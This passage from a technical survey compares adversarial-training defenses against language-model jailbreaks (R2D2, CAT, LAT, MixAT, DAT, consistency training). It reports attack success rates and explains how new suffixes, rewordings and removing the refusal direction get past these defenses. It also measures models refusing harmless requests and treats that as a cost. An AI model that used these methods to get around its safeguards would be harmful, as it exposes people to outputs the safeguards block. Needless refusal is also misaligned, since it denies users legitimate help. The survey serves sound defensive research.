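| Zero-shot prompts by an attacker model | 60.0% | 7.2% |
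| Few-shot prompts by an attacker model | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP (branching rewriting) | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP, prompts made on another model | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% |

Across the seven suffix methods, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 63.0% on Zephyr and 2.7% on R2D2. R2D2 was trained only against GCG, so its protection carried over to other ways of optimizing a suffix. The GCG result (first row) is better evidence than a test on stored strings would have been, because the suffixes were optimized against the finished R2D2 model.

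R2D2's protection against rewritten requests was much weaker. TAP, in which one language model keeps revising a request in ordinary language, still succeeded 60.8% of the time, only 5.7 points less than on Zephyr. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time and TAP only 9.3%. R2D2 therefore resisted GCG, the attack used in its training, better than Llama-2-7B-Chat did, but was far more vulnerable to TAP. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may need several different attacks to give general protection.

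The loss of general ability looked small at first. On MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation scored out of 10, R2D2 got 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct, a standard chat model from the same developer, got 6.5. But MT-Bench is not designed to measure needless refusals. *MixAT* later included R2D2 in tests that measure them.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 56.2% | 56.1% |
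| MT-Bench, rescaled to 100 | 61.4 | 50.2 |
| Answers to 40 simple harmless questions | 100% | 30.0% |
| Answers to 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous | 98.8% | 33.6% |

R2D2 kept its knowledge but refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests in both sets. The 40 simple questions are phrased like HarmBench's harmful requests, so the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. This is a serious drawback, and it makes the low attack success rates less impressive, since a model that refuses so readily will also refuse many harmful requests.

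### The suffix as a cue to refuse

HarmBench's detailed results suggest that R2D2 learned to recognize suffixes. A hundred of the requests are contextual, meaning they ask for something harmful based on an accompanying passage of text. R2D2 complied with 48.0% of these when they had no suffix and 0.0% when they had GCG suffixes optimized on other models.

The attack unexpectedly made R2D2 safer, more likely because R2D2 reacted to the suffix itself than because the suffixes garbled the requests. Zephyr complied with 86.0% of the plain contextual requests and 82.3% of those carrying the transferred suffixes, so garbling can explain only a little of the effect.

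The training data would encourage this, because R2D2's refusal examples are all prompts that GCG has altered, and its ordinary conversations presumably contain nothing similar. A model could fit both kinds of example fairly well by refusing whenever a prompt contains strange text, without getting better at judging whether a request is harmful. R2D2 must have learned more than that, since it also refused 99% of the plain requests in the simplest category. Still, some of its success against suffixes seems to come from detecting them. Adding harmless requests with strange suffixes and normal answers to the training data would make this shortcut less useful.

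### Later tests of R2D2

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) got harmful answers from R2D2 on all 50 of their test requests by adapting the prompt to the model and optimizing a suffix. R2D2's resistance to suffixes therefore depended on the rest of the prompt.

In 2025, *MixAT* confirmed that R2D2 resists suffixes better than other attacks. GCG succeeded on none of 40 requests, but at least one of the tested attacks succeeded on 77.5% of them. TAP's success rate was 15.0%, compared with 60.8% in 2024, while persuasion's was 65.0%, compared with 24.3%. The sample was small and the attacks may have had different settings, so the ranking of the non-suffix attacks is unreliable. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras et al., 2025) also reports getting past R2D2 by rewording requests, without any suffix.

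These seem to be the latest direct tests of R2D2. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents it as an example of developing attacks and defenses together, but as a defense it is now mainly of historical interest. Other defenses share its weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined three others that train on attack examples in the hope of resisting unseen attacks, and reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass such defenses.

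### A rule that leaves no doubt about harm

A defended model may give a harmful answer because its training data defined harm badly, for instance by omitting some kind of fraud, or because training failed to enforce an adequate definition. Ordinary jailbreak tests can't distinguish these two causes. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) rules out the first by defining an answer as unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". A computer can check this rule exactly, so any failure must come from enforcement.

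A classifier can define acceptable output surprisingly badly. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to screen Llama-2-Chat's answers to factual reading questions, it rejected 64.3% of them. The classifier was built for harmful requests, not for this use, but a model trained to satisfy it might learn some strange rules.

For the purple rule, the researchers generated 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", such as which basketball team wears purple. They used 2,841 for training and 285 for the final test. They fine-tuned three models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred answer avoided the word and the other contained it. Training raised the share of answers that avoided the word from between 11% and 15% to 100% for all three models.

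GCG suffixes broke this defense almost completely. Kim and colleagues then collected suffixes that worked against the fine-tuned models, attached them to half of the training questions and continued training. They used a small, fixed set of suffixes (ten according to the main text, 20 according to the appendix). They tested the resulting model with ten other suffixes, also optimized against the model before adversarial training, and then with new suffixes optimized against the finished model. The table shows the defense rate, which is the share of test questions that the model answered without the word.

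| Model | Old suffixes, before adversarial training | Old suffixes, after it | New suffixes, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 1.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.0% | 100% | 7.7% |

(Llama-IT is an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama model.)

The models did better in the middle column than memorization alone would explain. None of the ten test suffixes appeared in training, so the models had learned something common to suffixes optimized against the earlier model. But the protection did not extend to suffixes optimized against the new weights. A developer who tested only with old suffixes, even unseen ones, would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

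Llama-2-Chat is a partial exception. When Kim and colleagues attacked it using its usual chat template, which marks off the user's turn from the model's, the most they got was odd capitalizations such as "PUrPLE", which the rule permits. The 7.7% comes from an attack without the template. Anyone running the open model can leave the template out, but users of an ordinary chat window can't, so adversarial training may have given the model useful protection in that setting.

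### What the defense costs the attacker

Adversarial training also made some of the searches much longer. These are the suffix lengths and GCG steps that Kim and colleagues needed:

| Model | No defense | After DPO | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
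| Llama-2-Chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps (no template) |

For Llama-IT, adversarial training tripled the suffix length and more than quadrupled the number of search steps. For Vicuna, the length stayed the same and the number of steps halved. The DPO step counts are averages over 30 suffixes, while the counts after adversarial training are for the single best suffix, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign that the extra training made Vicuna harder to attack. A search took about 12 hours on average on one A100, which might deter a casual attacker but not a determined one.

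Adversarial training on suffixes also made the models worse at handling translated questions, even though half of the training questions had no suffix. When Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French, the models trained with DPO avoided "violet", the French word for purple, in at least 98% of answers. After adversarial training, the rates were 68.1% for Llama-IT, 24.6% for Vicuna and 73.3% for Llama-2-Chat.

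The Purple Problem is strong evidence against training on a fixed set of suffixes, but weaker evidence about training on suffixes that are updated along the way. Kim and colleagues did one round of adversarial training without updating the suffixes. R2D2 did update them, and new GCG suffixes then succeeded only 5.5% of the time. The updates may explain much of the difference, but so may the attacks, since Kim and colleagues lengthened the suffix and the search until they succeeded, whereas HarmBench applied a standard attack. Running the stronger search against R2D2 would help to separate these explanations.

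The defense rates are also not reliable forecasts for real jailbreaks, because it is unclear how closely a rule about one word resembles a rule about harm. A ban on one word is simple to define but may not be easy to learn. A chat model has already learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and refusal training can build on that, but nothing in its earlier training marks the word "purple" as forbidden. The attacker's task is easier too, because one use of the word anywhere in the answer counts as success, while a useful harmful answer has to be long and mostly correct.

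### The feature behind the string

Adversarial training on particular suffixes may not protect a model against a dominant benign feature, because many strings can probably produce that feature. Zhao and colleagues optimized one suffix that made Llama-2-7B answer in numbered points. If a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests carrying that suffix, the model may learn to recognize the string, or strange strings in general, and remain just as susceptible to the numbered style. An attacker could then search for another string that produces the same style, or ask for it in ordinary words.

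This is an inference, and no published experiment seems to test it directly. The closest evidence is that new suffixes defeated the models in the Purple Problem, and that R2D2 failed when Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the structure of the prompt. But those attacks aimed to produce a forbidden output, not a harmless style, and neither study checked whether the new prompts worked through the same internal features as the old ones. The new prompts may have exploited different weaknesses.

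Refreshed training could, in principle, do better. If the model learns to refuse one numbered-points string, the inner search can find others, and eventually the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to stop the style itself from overriding refusal. That requires the search to keep finding such strings. GCG optimizes for an agreeable opening, an objective that doesn't favor lists, so it might exploit other weaknesses throughout training and leave this one unfixed.

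A direct test would start with suffixes that make a model answer in numbered points, optimized only on harmless prompts, as in Zhao and colleagues' first experiment. Researchers would train the model to refuse harmful requests with those suffixes and to keep answering harmless ones in numbered points. They would then optimize new suffixes for the same style, again using only harmless prompts, and attach them to both kinds of request. If the new suffixes still produced lists and harmful answers, the training would have blocked only the old suffixes. If they produced lists on harmless prompts and refusals on harmful ones, the training would have stopped the style from overriding refusal while preserving the style itself. If no suffix could produce lists any more, the defense would have worked by destroying an ability that users want.

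## Whether adversarial training carries over to longer suffixes and new attacks

R2D2 resisted suffixes from optimizers that weren't used in its training but failed against reworded requests. An attacker can also use a longer suffix than any in the training data. A defense that works against one of these changes may fail against another, so it needs to be tested separately against longer suffixes, new optimizers and attacks in ordinary language.

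### A square-root rule for suffix length

A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to work with, but long suffixes are slow to optimize, so training on them takes a lot of compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the trainer can use much shorter suffixes than the attacker, because the training length needs to grow only with the square root of the attack length. A trainer who expects suffixes four times as long would need to double the length used in training.

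The proof covers a transformer with one attention layer and no nonlinear steps, which is far simpler than a chatbot. Its prompt is a small regression problem instead of text. The prompt contains N example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each yᵢ equals w · xᵢ for a hidden vector w, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The attacker appends M more pairs and may shift each of their x vectors by up to ε. The error is half the squared gap between the prediction and the true value, under the worst shifts the attacker can find.

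Suppose the entries of x are independent with variance 1, and each x has d of them. For a model trained against suffixes of length M_train and attacked with length M_test, the theorem then reduces to:

error ≤ 2d × [ (G_test + ε² A_test) / (G_train + ε² A_train)² + 1 ]

Here A = d M² / (N + M)² measures how strong an attack with a suffix of length M can be, and G = 1 + (d + 1) / (N + M) is close to 1 when the prompt is long.

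The square root comes from the fraction. All the appended pairs can push the prediction the same way, so the total push grows with M_test and the squared error with M_test². Training against suffixes makes the model shrink the weight it gives to its examples, to 1 / (G_train + ε² A_train), which falls roughly as 1 / M_train². The error depends on the square of that weight. The part of the bound that the attacker controls is therefore proportional to:

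M_test² / M_train⁴

This quantity is 0.09 for training on 10 pairs against 30, 20 against 120, and 40 against 480. By this measure, if training is adequate in the first case, it should also be adequate in the other two.

Training on more pairs than the rule requires still lowers the bound. With d = 10, N = 100, ε² = 10 and an attack of 100 pairs, the bound is 160 after training on 10 pairs, 55 after 20 and 21 after 100. Training at the square root of the attack length therefore gives a bound almost eight times as high as training at the full length. The theorem implies only that the bound stops growing if both lengths increase together.

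A bigger problem is that the bound can never fall below 2d, which is 20 in this example. A model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would have an average error of d/2, or 5, and no suffix could increase it. The theorem therefore can't show that training produces a model that is both robust and useful. Shrinking the weight moves the model towards always answering zero, much as a chatbot could resist every suffix by refusing everything.

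### Longer suffixes on real models

The experiments on real models are more persuasive than the proof. Fu and colleagues trained five open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate (ASR) by at least 30% at every attack length. When GCG was also the test attack, the correlation between ASR and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 for all five models.

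This supports the idea that short training suffixes protect against longer ones, but it is weak evidence for the square root in particular. The plain ratio M_test / M_train also rises with longer attacks and falls with longer training suffixes, so it would probably correlate with the ASR too. Comparing the two ratios on the same results would be a better test. The longest attack was also much shorter than the 300 tokens that Kim and colleagues used against some of their models in the Purple Problem.

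Training on shorter suffixes saves a moderate amount of time. Training Vicuna took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. If the time keeps rising at that rate, training on 120 tokens would take about 36 hours, so the shorter suffixes save a bit more than half.

### Suffixes from other optimizers

Fu and colleagues also attacked the GCG-trained models with four other suffix methods. Two of them, AmpleGCG and AutoDAN (not the HarmBench template method of the same name), almost never succeeded in most cases. AmpleGCG generates suffixes with a separate model that learned from earlier GCG runs, so its failure may show only that old kinds of suffix stop working, as they did in the Purple Problem.

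BEAST and GCQ, which search for suffixes greedily, are better tests. The square-root ratio's correlation with GCQ's success was about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, but 0.0 on Llama 3. Its correlation with BEAST's success was 0.58 on Qwen2.5 and 0.26 on Llama 3. Where the correlation was not significant, the attack success rate still stayed at or below 50%. GCG training therefore gives some protection against other optimizers, but the rule for choosing a training length doesn't reliably apply to them.

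Adversarial training reduced the success of PAIR, an attack without a suffix in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request, but training on longer suffixes did not reduce it further. PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests against the original Vicuna, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. On Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 71% to 20% with 5 tokens and was 26% with 50. Most of the gain against PAIR probably comes from training the models to refuse harmful requests, whatever follows them. DeepInception, another attack without a suffix, wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. Its success rate fell to 0% on both models once the training suffixes had 20 tokens.

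### Training on altered embeddings

Embedding-space training avoids the search for strings. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, alter the vectors that represent the request's own tokens, adding a small vector δ to each. The inner search takes ten gradient steps to find the δ that makes a harmful answer most likely. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then changes the weights to minimize:

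−log P(refusal | x + δ) + log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(ordinary answer | ordinary request)

The three terms do the same work as those in R2D2's loss. CAT differs mainly in what the inner search may change.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT made small open models more robust to GCG and, on most of them, to PAIR. This is surprising because CAT never adds a suffix, and most of its altered embeddings correspond to no real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the reason as unclear and tries to explain it with the same kind of linear transformer that Fu and colleagues used.

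Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the published p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on just four models. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) provide better support in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They found that embedding attacks and plain harmful requests predicted success rates for a whole set of attacks, with a linear correlation of 0.87. Such a correlation can be used to rank models, but a highly ranked model may still be vulnerable to some attacks.

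CAT needs much less compute than R2D2, but how much less depends on the unit. Xhonneux and colleagues count at least 299 times fewer passes through the model. *MixAT* uses GPU-hours and reports that CAT needed about 13 on Zephyr-7B, roughly a tenth of the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues reported for R2D2.

The two papers also report opposite rankings of the models against PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues measured an ASR of 40% on R2D2 and 10% on the CAT version of Zephyr. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the released CAT model. Both papers used 40 HarmBench requests, and sampling error can't explain a reversal this large. PAIR's results depend on the attacker model, the number of attempts and the judge, so a single PAIR score is poor evidence that a defense carries over to reworded requests.

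R2D2 tends to refuse harmless requests phrased like its training data, which is directly relevant to response styles. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own models. The models also tended to accept politely worded requests, even harmful ones. R2D2 would not tell a story on command but would if asked "Could you please". This link between phrasing and refusal is the reverse of the association that makes styled fine-tuning data dangerous, but an attacker can exploit it by changing the phrasing.

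### Training on altered hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters a model's hidden states instead of its token embeddings. Hidden states are hoped to represent concepts more directly, so that training against altered states removes more of the mechanisms behind harmful answers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues altered the states at four layers, only at the positions of the request's tokens. An inner search looked for changes that made the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, and an outer step trained the model to refuse despite them. An additional loss term kept the model's behavior on ordinary conversations close to the original.

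The Llama 3 8B experiment combined latent adversarial training (LAT) with embedding-space training and compared the result with plain refusal training, which used the same kind of loss but no attack.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-state attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled harmful opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
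| AutoPrompt (suffix) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

None of the test attacks appeared in training, so the last column is evidence of transfer. Refusal training without attacks (middle column) produced most of the reduction in GCG's success. The altered states mattered most against PAIR, where refusal training alone did not help. The experiment on this model does not separate the effect of hidden states from that of embeddings.

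On Llama 2, the combined method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, which again suggests that counting passes overstates the reduction in compute.

How often the training led to needless refusals seemed to depend on the test. The trained Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. But *MixAT* reports that the released LAT model answered 63.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, which sound dangerous, compared with 98.0% for the original model. Harmless requests that share only the style of harmful ones are evidently an easier test than those that also share their vocabulary.

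### Combining rewording with altered embeddings

MixAT changes the starting point of the search. In half of the batches, it rewords a harmful request x with one of 40 persuasion strategies and trains the model on r(x) + δ, where r(x) is the reworded request and δ is a small change to its embeddings. In the other half, it trains on x + δ. The loss has the same three parts as CAT's. The small changes to persuasive rewordings are meant to cover attacks that no small change to the plain request could reach.

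The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 40 requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven tests succeeded: the four attacks shown, evolved templates, human-written jailbreaks and the plain request. The last column is the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | Persuasion | TAP | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
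|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 7.5% | 30.0% | 47.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Hidden states (LAT), released model | 0.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Hidden states (LAT), retrained | 17.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Reworded requests only | 52.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
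| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Embedding training greatly reduced GCG's success but had no effect on TAP and PAIR. Training on reworded requests reduced the success of TAP and PAIR but not GCG's. Protection carried over to attacks that resembled the training attacks but hardly at all to others. MixAT did well against both kinds of attack because it combined both kinds of training, although it was still weakest against GCG until the researchers added GCG suffixes.

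Combining rewordings with altered embeddings also worked better than training on them in separate batches. The variant with separate batches left 37.5% of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 25.0% for MixAT, and answered fewer harmless requests.

Training with MixAT currently makes models refuse many more harmless requests, which is hard to accept in a general assistant. With MixAT, Llama 3 answered only 40.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, and Qwen2.5-14B answered 40.4%, while its original version answered 99.2%. Zephyr-7B answered 74.0%. The extra refusals don't by themselves explain MixAT's robustness, since Llama 3 trained with CAT refused almost as many harmless requests and still failed on 82.5% of the harmful ones.

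A trainer can adjust this balance after training. MixAT stores its changes in small add-on matrices. Multiplying them by a factor below 1 weakens the defense and restores some of the model's original behavior. On Zephyr, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss on the utility tests. Factors above 1 led to many more refusals.

*MixAT* retrained LAT with the public code but could not reproduce the released model's robustness. In the retrained LAT row, at least one attack succeeds on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40.0% for the released model. Training settings or a lucky run can therefore affect all these comparisons as much as the choice of method.

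### Attacks that read like ordinary text

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods neglect the range of requests used in training. Training can fail because the inner search misses the worst change to a request, or because the requests cover too little of natural language. Most research has worked on the search. But putting a harmful request into the past tense or translating it can defeat a model that withstands GCG, and neither change requires any optimization. A request for numbered points is likewise an ordinary sentence that the training set may lack.

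Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts with a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate prompts that might precede it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors, kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to defend, and applied CAT to those.

The same way of generating prompts also serves as an attack, called Inpainting. On 100 requests, it succeeded against Llama 3 8B 32% of the time after DAT, compared with 88% after CAT, 94% after LAT and 77% after MixAT with GCG suffixes. At least one of five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests after DAT and 77% after MixAT.

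The earlier defenses had looked robust because the usual attacks resembled the ones they trained on, so their failure against fluent prompts from a new source is a serious result. DAT's success against Inpainting is less impressive, because its training prompts also came from Inpainting. DAT did no better than MixAT against GCG and PAIR, which were not sources of its training prompts. GCG succeeded 8% of the time against DAT and 4% against MixAT, while PAIR succeeded 8% of the time against DAT and 3% against MixAT. MixAT had trained on GCG but not on PAIR. A fair test of DAT would use fluent attacks from a source that neither method had seen.

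In a separate experiment, raising the number of prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, while compliance with harmless requests stayed about the same. The prompts' quality mattered more than their number. With one effective prompt per behavior, 46% of attacks failed, compared with 39% with 16 ineffective ones.

DAT and CAT both reduced Llama 3's compliance on XSTest from 66.0% to 46.4%. *MixAT* reports 98.0% for the original model, so the two studies must have run or scored XSTest differently. Only the changes within each study are comparable.

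Working backwards from answers to prompts might work well against jailbreaks that use dominant benign features. A trainer could start with harmful answers written as numbered points, verse or program code and generate prompts that lead to them, so the training set would include ordinary ways of asking for each style. The trainer would still have to choose the styles and add harmless requests for the same ones, or the model might start refusing to write lists.

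### New strategies and lists of skills

Attackers also invent strategies, and language models can now help them. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacker model that starts with ideas from research papers on jailbreaks and competes with a defender. After one round of training, the attacker's single-message attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a LAT model it had not trained against. The defender then trains on the strategies that worked, which applies the idea of refreshing suffixes to whole strategies.

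*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) offers more hope of preparing models for new attacks. It treats new jailbreaks as recombinations of a limited set of skills found in earlier ones, so a model trained on many combinations of those skills might already be ready for future attacks.

Such a list probably could not cover harmless styles. A researcher sorting known jailbreaks into skills would identify role play or false authority, which people designed to deceive a model, but could easily treat answering in numbered points as part of the request because it is not a trick. A list built from attacks on one model could also miss a style that is dangerous only on another. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, for example, verse was dangerous on Mistral-7B but not on Llama-2-7B. Measuring which harmless styles weaken refusal on the model at hand would fix some of this, but the list would then describe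 that model rather than jailbreaks in general.

A defense may also need fewer attack examples than this suggests. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that rescales selected attention heads in a model. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes to the training data raised that only to 96.6%, and needless refusals were about 10% in both cases.

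Other results conflict with that. Xhonneux and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma without attacks did not improve robustness, while the refusal training of Sheshadri and colleagues provided most of the protection against GCG on Llama 3. The models and losses differ, so it isn't clear what explains the difference. Studies of adversarial training therefore need a control trained without attacks. Otherwise, researchers may credit the attacks with gains that came from refusal training alone. *Steering Beyond the Support* goes further in this direction by simulating the internal states of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak.

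### What predicts a suffix's transfer

Research on attacks can also help show what a defense has to change. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, optimized 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four ordinary safety-trained models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gives 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

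Their main measure uses the refusal direction v, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. If a(p) is the state after request p and a(p + s) the state after the request with suffix s, the suffix's push is:

push = a(p) · v − a(p + s) · v

A large push means the suffix makes the request look less like something to refuse. The study also measured how strongly the request alone aligned with v and how far the suffix moved the state in other directions.

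Push was the best predictor of success overall. With the other measures held at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5, 32 on Vicuna and 37 on Llama 2, but by only 3 on Llama 3.2. Requests that aligned more strongly with refusal were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Movement in other directions had small and inconsistent effects once push was accounted for. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

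This evidence is partly circular, as are the correlations that Zhao and colleagues used to measure dominance, because any suffix that prevents refusal will tend to show a large push. Ball and colleagues ran a more useful test by rewarding push during the search for suffixes. On Llama 3.2, the best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the strongest settings lowered it. This supports a causal role for push, though apparently a modest one on that model.

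How well a jailbreak transfers also depends on the models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, across 20 open models and 33 attacks, jailbreaks transferred better when the two models had similar internal states on harmless prompts and when the attack was strong on the first model. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way can fail on different prompts even when their average vulnerability is nearly the same. A stored suffix may therefore fail on a retrained model only because that model has different weaknesses.

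A predictor of suffix transfer can't simply be reused to predict defense transfer. Ball and colleagues measured fixed suffixes on fixed models, but adversarial training changes the model, which changes the refusal direction and the push that a given suffix produces. After training, the old suffixes might produce no push, while a new search finds others that produce as much as the old ones did before.

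Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, attacked versions of Llama 2 7B by removing a refusal direction from their internal states. The model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) held up better than the others when the direction came from a different model, but worse when it came from the LAT model itself. LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions, which made it easier to remove for someone who could examine the trained model. A test that used only directions from other models would have shown an improvement and missed this weakness.

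A more useful predictor would be how far a new search can push the finished model's state away from refusal. Researchers could measure this maximum on models trained with CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT, and check whether attacks left out of training succeed less often on models with a lower maximum. The test should include suffixes that carry only a harmless style, such as the numbered-points suffix. If that suffix works by pushing the state away from refusal, a defense that limits the push should stop it too. But the suffix may instead make "1." the most likely opening while the refusal signal stays high, in which case a defense could limit the push and still not stop it.

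## Training a model to ignore text that does not change the request

A model that refuses a harmful request should still refuse it when someone adds "answer in numbered points". Consistency training teaches this with pairs of prompts, one plain and one altered. The model is trained to respond to the altered prompt as it did to the plain one, so nobody has to write refusals.

### The decision and the style

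Let x be a request and w(x) the same request with added text. If the added text leaves the request itself unchanged, the developer wants:

P(comply | w(x)) = P(comply | x)

This covers only the decision to comply. The style of the answer may still follow the added text.

Training the model to give the same answer to both prompts would go too far, because some added text should affect the answer. A user who asks for a list should get one. Added text can also change the request itself. "Write a phishing email" is harmful, but adding "and label every warning sign for our staff training" changes what the user wants, and the model might reasonably answer.

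The table gives invented compliance rates for a harmless request (how composting works) and a harmful one (how to steal someone's identity), each with and without an instruction to answer in numbered points. It covers a model before training, two ways the training could go wrong, and the intended result.

| Prompt | Before training | Refuses all lists | Ignores the style | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
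| Composting, plain | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Composting, numbered points | 99%, as a list | 2% | 99%, as prose | 99%, as a list |
| Identity theft, plain | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Identity theft, numbered points | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The harmful pair can't distinguish the last three columns, because the 58-point gap has closed in all of them. Only the harmless pair shows whether the model still writes lists. The training data therefore needs harmless requests with the same added text, and the targets should be the lists the model already writes. For the harmful request, the model's refusal of the plain version is a good target, since a refusal doesn't need to be a list. SafeStyle creates a similar contrast by mixing styled refusals into a customer's harmless styled data.

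### Matching answers or internal states

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT, which trains a model on answers to stop irrelevant cues in a prompt from biasing its reasoning. They found that training on one kind of bias also reduced eight others.

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. The initial model first answers the plain prompt x, which gives a target answer y. Training then makes that answer more likely after the altered prompt by minimizing:

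−Σₜ log P(yₜ | w(x), earlier tokens of y)

They also developed activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal states on the two prompts. Let h(p) be the state of the model in training at one layer and one token of prompt p, and h₀(p) the corresponding state of the initial model, which stays fixed. ACT minimizes:

average over layers and matching tokens of ‖h(w(x)) − h₀(x)‖²

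ACT trains only on the longest run of tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. This run includes the request if the added text comes before it, but only the closing markers of the chat format if the added text comes after it, as an adversarial suffix does. Irpan and colleagues say that this makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, but that ACT still reduced them.

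In a test before this training, the plain prompt's internal states were copied into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49% without the copying. Copying the states at only one layer gave 65%.

ACT comes close to directly penalizing dominance, which is Zhao and colleagues' measure of a suffix's influence on the last hidden state. In principle, it also covers suffixes that make "1." the likely opening without weakening the refusal signal, because if the last token's states match exactly with and without the suffix, so do the probabilities of the answer's first token. Later tokens can still draw on the added text, so it can still affect the answer's style somewhat.

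In one published example, the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to play a boastful expert and asked for help making an illegal drug. The model gave a standard refusal after BCT, whereas after ACT it stayed in character but withheld the instructions. Irpan and colleagues report that ACT produced more answers of this kind than BCT did, but they give no count.

### Fewer jailbreaks and more needless refusals

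For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped HarmBench requests in role play, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples.

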